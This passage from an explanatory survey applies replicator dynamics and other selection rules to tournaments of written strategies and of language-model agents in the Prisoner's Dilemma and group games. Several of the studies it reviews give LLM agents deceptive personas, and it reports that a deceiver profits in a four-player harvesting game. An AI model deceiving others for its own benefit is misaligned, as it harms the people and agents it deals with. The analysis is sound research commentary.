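Glass offers a second reading of the softmax equation, in which no population evolves. People about to enter a tournament don't know which strategies the others will submit, but each can assign a probability to every strategy. They know the others are reasoning about the same problem, so they should expect strategies that do well against the likely field to be more common. A belief is self-consistent if people who hold it would choose strategies with the probabilities it assigns.

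Entrants also have private reasons for preferring one document to another. If these reasons follow the extreme-value distribution described earlier and are independent across people and documents, the self-consistent beliefs are the logit rest points. Each round of the formula represents a step of deliberation, and the starting shares represent the entrants' initial guesses about the field.

On this reading, the two outcomes at β = 20 are beliefs that could each be self-fulfilling. Entrants who begin with different guesses could settle on different beliefs, so that some submit the coalition and others Chivalry. Total payoffs differ by only 0.3% between the two outcomes, but when players following different norms meet, both get 40% less than they would by sharing.

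The belief reading also gives a reason to avoid weakly dominated strategies, because if every opponent has some chance of appearing, such a strategy has a lower expected payoff than the one that dominates it. Glass presents this as an advantage over Nash equilibrium, which allows everyone to be Selfish. But at the enforcement rest point, the coalition's advantage over Conditional cooperator is tiny and its share is larger by only about four parts in a million, so almost every choice between the two depends on private reasons.

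The equal thirds therefore depend on the assumption that private reasons are independent for every document, even for two that behave alike. This is the red-bus/blue-bus problem again. If Anti-exploiter and Universalizability were one entry, the four remaining strategies in the protection outcome would have about a quarter each.

### How far the results reach

All of these results come from one researcher's analysis of nine documents, about 500 words in total. Dominance here always means dominance within a particular list of documents. Glass points out that no strategy could be even weakly dominant against every possible document, because someone could always write another that recognises it and treats it differently.

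Duclaux and colleagues tested this by adding two programs to their list that cooperate with everyone except one named opponent, which for one of them was DupocBot. The population then reached full cooperation from 97.5% of starts, down from 100%. In some runs, the new programs let defectors persist for a very long time, because DupocBot can spread among defectors only by meeting its own copies. Adding two more programs that reason from proofs, one of which behaves much like DupocBot but isn't a target, brought full cooperation back to 100% of starts.

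## What have tournaments of language models shown?

In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, a language model only judged how written strategies would act. In other tournaments, the models competed, either by choosing every move or by writing a strategy before the match for a program to carry out.

### Seven evolutionary tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven evolutionary tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Six of them had 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. Every pair of agents played one match per phase, for a total of 276 matches per phase. Each tournament had five phases, so the population could change four times.

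Before each move, a model received the rules, the chance that the match would end after that move, and the history of play. It wrote a short explanation and then chose its move. The "basic" runs used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the "advanced" runs used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A seventh tournament, with 20 agents, added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may play differently.

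The classic strategies included tit for tat, Grim, and these:

- Generous tit for tat forgives one defection in ten.
- Suspicious tit for tat opens with a defection.
- Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches.
- Bayesian estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply.

The other four were Random, Alternator, Gradual (which punishes more after each new defection) and Prober (which defects early to test its opponent). The table gives the populations in the fifth phase. In the 24-agent runs, every classic strategy not listed still had its two copies.

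| Run, with the chance of ending after each move | Gemini | OpenAI | Other strategies whose numbers changed | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-Stay 6, Grim 5, Bayesian 3 | Alternator, Prober, Random, Suspicious |
| Basic, 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit for tat 3, Prober 1 | none |
| Advanced, 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian 7, Prober 1, Suspicious 1 | Alternator, Random |
| Advanced, 25% | 2 | 2 | none | none |
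| Advanced, 75% | 16 | 0 | Suspicious 8 | all others |
| Advanced, 10%, Random put back each phase | 3 | 2 | Bayesian 4, Generous 4, Gradual 3, Win-Stay 3, Random 1 | Alternator, Prober, Suspicious |
| Three companies, 10%, four copies each at the start | 6 | 3 | Bayesian 6, Claude 5 | Random |

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the language models were highly competitive, since only one of them ever died out. But none of them took over. In every run except the 75% run, no entry ended with more than 30% of the population, and Bayesian, an ordinary program, finished with at least as many copies as any language model.

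The run with a 75% chance of a match ending after each move had the clearest winner, and the payoffs explain why. If a match continues with probability δ after each move, a player facing tit for tat earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average by always cooperating and 5 + δ/(1 − δ) by always defecting. When the chance of ending is 10%, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. At 25%, cooperating still earns more, 12 points to 8. At 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5.33, so defection does better even against a player who retaliates.

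Gemini cooperated on 85% of its moves in the advanced 10% run, 77% in the 25% run and 2% in the 75% run. The OpenAI model cooperated on 88%, 87% and 96% in the same runs. Gemini therefore adapted to the length of the matches, but its result in the 75% run required little skill. Always Defect, which was not among the classic strategies, would have played almost exactly as Gemini did. Once only Gemini and Suspicious tit for tat remained, both defected nearly all the time and earned about 1 point per move. Their final numbers, 16 and 8, reflect a tie rather than a balance between different payoffs.

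### How rounding chose the survivors

The rule in these tournaments is a form of power reweighting, with three extra steps:

1. Divide each strategy's average score per move by the average over all strategies present, counting each strategy once however many copies it has.
2. Square the result, multiply it by the strategy's number of copies, and round to the nearest whole number.
3. If there are too many agents, remove copies of the lowest scorer, one at a time, moving on to the next lowest when it has none left. If there are too few, add copies of the highest scorer.

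The squaring alone lets a strategy survive when a mixture of strategies dominates it but no single strategy does, as Viossat's criterion implies. The rounding has a much larger effect here. A strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores at least 11.8% above the average, and loses one only if it scores more than 13.4% below.

This explains why nothing changed over five phases in the advanced 25% run. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe 25% as a sweet spot for stability, but the unchanged numbers show only that every score stayed within those limits. A strategy that scored 10% below average in all four updates would have kept both copies under the rounded rule, but with exact shares it would have shrunk to 43% of its initial size relative to an average strategy.

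The third step can have the opposite effect and turn a small gap into a large loss. In the third phase of the three-company run, there were five copies each of Bayesian, Gemini and the OpenAI model, four of Claude and one of Random. Suppose that Bayesian, Gemini and Claude scored 2.9, the OpenAI model 2.8 and Random 2.0. The average over the five strategies is 2.7, and the squared scores give:

| | Bayesian | Gemini | Claude | OpenAI | Random | Total |
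|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| After squaring | 5.77 | 5.77 | 4.61 | 5.38 | 0.55 | 22.1 |
| After rounding | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 23 |
| After removing three | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 20 |

The last row matches the population that Payne and Alloui-Cros report for the next phase. In this example, which uses invented scores, a deficit of 0.1 points is enough for the OpenAI model to lose two of its five copies. With exact shares, it would have kept the equivalent of 4.9 copies.

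The only extinction of a language model fits the same pattern. In the second update of the 75% run, Gemini and Suspicious tit for tat gained seven copies between them. Generous tit for tat, tit for tat and the OpenAI model each lost both copies, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift lost one, as happens when the rule removes the seven lowest-ranked agents. The OpenAI model was doing badly, but the removal step probably made it disappear sooner than the squared scores alone would have.

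Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once, and match lengths and some of the strategies were random. In the advanced 10% run, the OpenAI model ended with three copies and Gemini with two, although their average scores were 2.803 and 2.793. The order was reversed in the run that kept putting Random back. A difference of one copy in a single run is weak evidence about which model is better. The collapse of cooperation at 75% is more convincing because it is expected from the payoffs.

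### Predicting a takeover from a payoff table

Another approach is to measure how well each type does against every other type and then apply the replicator equation to the resulting table. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, did this with agents that wrote programs. The agents all used the same model, Kimi K2, but each had one of three instructions: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where it helped. Agents met in pairs for ten rounds. In each round, both agents read the program their opponent had used in the previous round, then wrote a program to play a ten-move game.

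The result depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so which type won depended on the starting shares. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin but loses 2 points when the opponent takes one of their colour. In this game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture.

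Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperators did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because programs like tit for tat are short and hard to exploit, while the Coin Game also requires reasoning about positions. Consistent with this explanation, programs became simpler over time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and more complex in the Coin Game. Deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents in either game.

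The payoffs behind these predictions are averages over ten runs per pairing, so they contain sampling error. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) measured how much that error matters. Each agent was Gemma 3, a small open model, with one of three personas. Neutral agents only maximised their payoff, benevolent agents avoided taking advantage of others, and deceptive agents misled others for their own benefit. Each pairing played 15 games of 30 rounds, with 10% of moves flipped by accident. In one version, the agents could send each other messages.

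| Points per round to | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The paper doesn't label this table, but it fits the version with messages. Benevolent agents earn the most against every type, so they strictly dominate the other two and should take over from any mixture that contains them. But their lead over neutral agents is only 0.01 when nearly everyone is neutral and 0.06 when nearly everyone is benevolent. With just these two types present, tiny changes to the table produce every possible outcome of a two-strategy game:

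| Change to the table | Benevolent lead when rare | Benevolent lead when common | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 0.06 | benevolent takes over |
| two neutral agents earn 2.35, not 2.33 | −0.01 | 0.06 | tipping point at 14% benevolent |
| two benevolent agents earn 1.83, not 1.90 | 0.01 | −0.01 | stable mixture at 50% |
| both changes | −0.01 | −0.01 | neutral takes over |

To test the prediction's reliability, Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled their games 2,000 times and recalculated the table each time. With messages, a benevolent population was stable in 70% of the samples. If the gap of 0.06 changes sign in about 30% of samples, its standard error is about 0.11, far larger than the 0.01 gap between benevolent and neutral agents in a neutral population. The data therefore hardly show which of the two does better there. Even if both gaps are real, benevolent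 agents starting at 1% among neutral ones would need about 300 rounds of exponential reweighting with β = 1 to reach half the population.

The prediction that deceptive agents die out is much safer, because they earn at least 0.1 less than benevolent agents against every type and 0.65 less against neutral agents. Without messages, the neutral population was stable most often, in 86% of samples, while the deceptive population was stable in 26%.

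Results differed in a four-player game in which each agent chose every round between harvesting apples and cleaning up pollution that would otherwise stop the apples growing. When agents could send messages, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round, while the benevolent ones earned 1.38 each. Without messages, the figures were 3.76 and 2.14. Tirapongprasert and colleagues applied the replicator equation only to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but these payoffs suggest that a few deceivers would spread in the group game, where cooperators can't withhold the benefits of cleaning from a particular cheat.

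### Populations of twelve

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a method that several later studies have used. A language model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and a model turns them into code. Each agent in a population has one of these three attitudes and plays a random strategy of that kind in each match. The population then follows a Moran process, in which agents with higher payoffs reproduce more often, until all agents have the same attitude. Every run therefore ends in a takeover, and the method measures how often each attitude wins.

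Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the method to two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) then tested models from four Chinese laboratories: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. Both studies used 12 agents, matches of 1,000 moves and 500 runs per condition. Both asked for strategies in three ways: a direct request, the same request followed by self-criticism and a rewrite, and a story that hid the game.

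Each population started with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. In half of the conditions, each move had a 10% chance of flipping. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the aggressive attitude took over, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and request, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Start (aggressive : cooperative : neutral) | Western models | Chinese models | By chance alone |
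|---|---|---|---|
| 4:4:4 | 12.9% (2 to 27) | 12.5% (1 to 23) | 33.3% |
| 4:4:4, moves can flip | 28.8% (14 to 40) | 34.9% (25 to 44) | 33.3% |
| 8:2:2 | 41.8% (12 to 65) | 42.4% (17 to 70) | 66.7% |
| 8:2:2, moves can flip | 64.5% (52 to 77) | 68.2% (55 to 80) | 66.7% |

The last column shows the aggressive agents' starting share, which would be their chance of taking over if all attitudes earned the same. Aggressive agents took over much less often than that without flipped moves, and about as often with them. Flipping moves therefore removed most of the cooperators' advantage but didn't give aggressive agents a consistent one.

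Chance also explains how a strictly dominated attitude could win. The strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote in response to the direct request earned these payoffs:

| Points to | against aggressive | against cooperative | against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Cooperative | 1.07 | 3.00 | 2.90 |

Exponential reweighting would eliminate the aggressive attitude from any mixture that includes cooperators. In a population with eight aggressive agents out of 12, the cooperators earn about 1.58 on average and the aggressive agents 1.04. The aggressive attitude still took over in 22% of runs that started from this population, because a few unlucky replacements can remove all four other agents.

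In other cases, the payoffs have a tipping point. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote strategies from the story, aggressive agents earned 1.29 against each other, while cooperators earned 0.99 against them. If the population has only these two attitudes, cooperators must make up more than 28% of it to earn more than aggressive agents. In runs that started with eight aggressive agents and two cooperators, the aggressive attitude took over 65% of the time, almost exactly its starting share.

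Self-criticism often helped the aggressive strategies. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies took over in 12% of runs from the 8:2:2 start after the direct request, and in 59% after the model revised its strategies.

Zúñiga Bolívar also found that the cooperative attitude won more runs than either of the others in 10 of 12 combinations for the Western models, and *Not a Monolith* found the same in 6 of 12 for the Chinese ones. This difference means little, because cooperative and neutral strategies usually cooperate with each other and earn about 3 points each, so once the aggressive agents have gone, luck mostly decides which of the two takes over. With Kimi and the direct request, the cooperative and neutral attitudes each won 49% of runs. When Zúñiga Bolívar used another model to convert a tenth of the Chinese models' strategies into code, the count rose from 6 to 9.

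The differences between the laboratories are larger. After the direct request, the aggressive attitude took over from a balanced start in 9% of runs for DeepSeek, 8% for GLM, 2% for Kimi and 1% for Qwen. Both studies tested such differences and found several of them significant. But the 500 runs reuse the same 75 strategies, so the tests account for chance in the Moran process but not for chance in which strategies the model wrote. The prompt also matters about as much as the laboratory. Qwen's rate rose from 1% to 14% when it wrote strategies from the story.

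### Groups within a population of 512

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Each user chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes (Collective or Selfish), giving six types. The models had already written 512 strategies of each type for each game.

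The assistants played three games of 20 rounds, in groups of either 4 or 64:

- In the public goods game, players can contribute 1 point to a pot, which doubles and is shared equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half of the group contributes, and those who don't contribute keep 1 extra point.
- In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows only if enough of them hold back.

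After each generation, every user compared payoffs with one random other user and copied that user's type under the pairwise copying rule, with β = 1 and payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1. A user's model and attitude also each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. In a population of 512, these mutations are too frequent to count as rare, so several types are present at once and none can take over permanently. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

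| Game | Group size | Collective users | Most common type | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | Gemini Selfish, 27% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | GPT Selfish, 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | GPT Selfish, 38% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | GPT Selfish, 80% | 23% |
| Common resource | 4 | 56% | Gemini Collective, 43% | 91% |
| Common resource | 64 | 19% | Claude Selfish, 38% | 15% |

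Selfish users became the large majority in all three games when groups had 64 members. In the public goods game, each contributed point is doubled and shared among the group, so a contributor gets back 2/4 of a point in a group of 4 and 2/64 in a group of 64. The contributor therefore loses 0.5 points in the small group and 0.97 in the large one. The mix of users also varies more among small groups. If 40% of users are Collective, about one Collective user in 16 is in a group of 4 made up entirely of Collective users, but this practically never happens in groups of 64.

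The 23% welfare in the collective risk game is close to the 24% a group gets when nobody contributes. That outcome scores above 0% because the worst case is falling one contributor short of the number needed, so that the contributions are wasted.

Willis and colleagues repeated the simulations with other values of β. With β = 4, GPT Selfish held 93% of the population in the collective risk game with large groups. In the common resource game with groups of 4, the Collective share fell to 12%, yet welfare rose to 94%, because most users had switched to Gemini Selfish, whose strategies tend to hold back in small groups despite their label. So the attitude in the prompt does not reliably predict what a strategy does.

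### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement about takeover and coexistence comes directly from the rules.

| Study | Rule | Can one type take over for good? | Can several types last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | squared payoffs, with rounding | yes | yes, even with unequal scores |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner; Tirapongprasert and colleagues | replicator equation | yes, in the limit | yes, if their payoffs balance or they cycle |
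| Zúñiga Bolívar, both studies | Moran process, run until one attitude is left | always happens | no |
| Willis and colleagues | pairwise copying, with mutation | no | yes |

The rules don't explain as easily why cooperative types won most runs among 12 agents while Selfish types did so well among 512. Zúñiga Bolívar noted this tension and left open whether population size or the selection rule caused it. Willis and colleagues' results make population size an unlikely explanation. They kept the population at 512, and raising only the group size from 4 to 64 cut the Collective share from 40% to 11% in the public goods game.

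Differences between the games are a better explanation. In a two-player match of 1,000 moves, a cooperator can stop cooperating with a defector and still cooperate with everyone else. In the group games, players see only how many others cooperated in the last round, so they can't punish a defector without also hurting the cooperators. Short matches also weaken retaliation, which is why cooperation collapsed when Payne and Alloui-Cros gave each match a 75% chance of ending after every move.

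GPT-5.4 Mini's defecting strategies did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where opponents can retaliate, and well in the public goods game, where they can't. When asked for aggressive strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model wrote ones that hardly ever cooperated, and from a balanced start they took over in just 2% of runs. Its Selfish strategies in the public goods game also defected most of the time, but they became the most common type in groups of 64.

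Results for deceptive agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma are harder to explain. These agents formed a stable population in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study, but Tirapongprasert and colleagues predicted that they would die out when agents could exchange messages. The two studies used different models. Agents wrote programs in the first study and chose every move in the second, and only the second had accidental moves and messages. We can't tell from these results which of the differences mattered.
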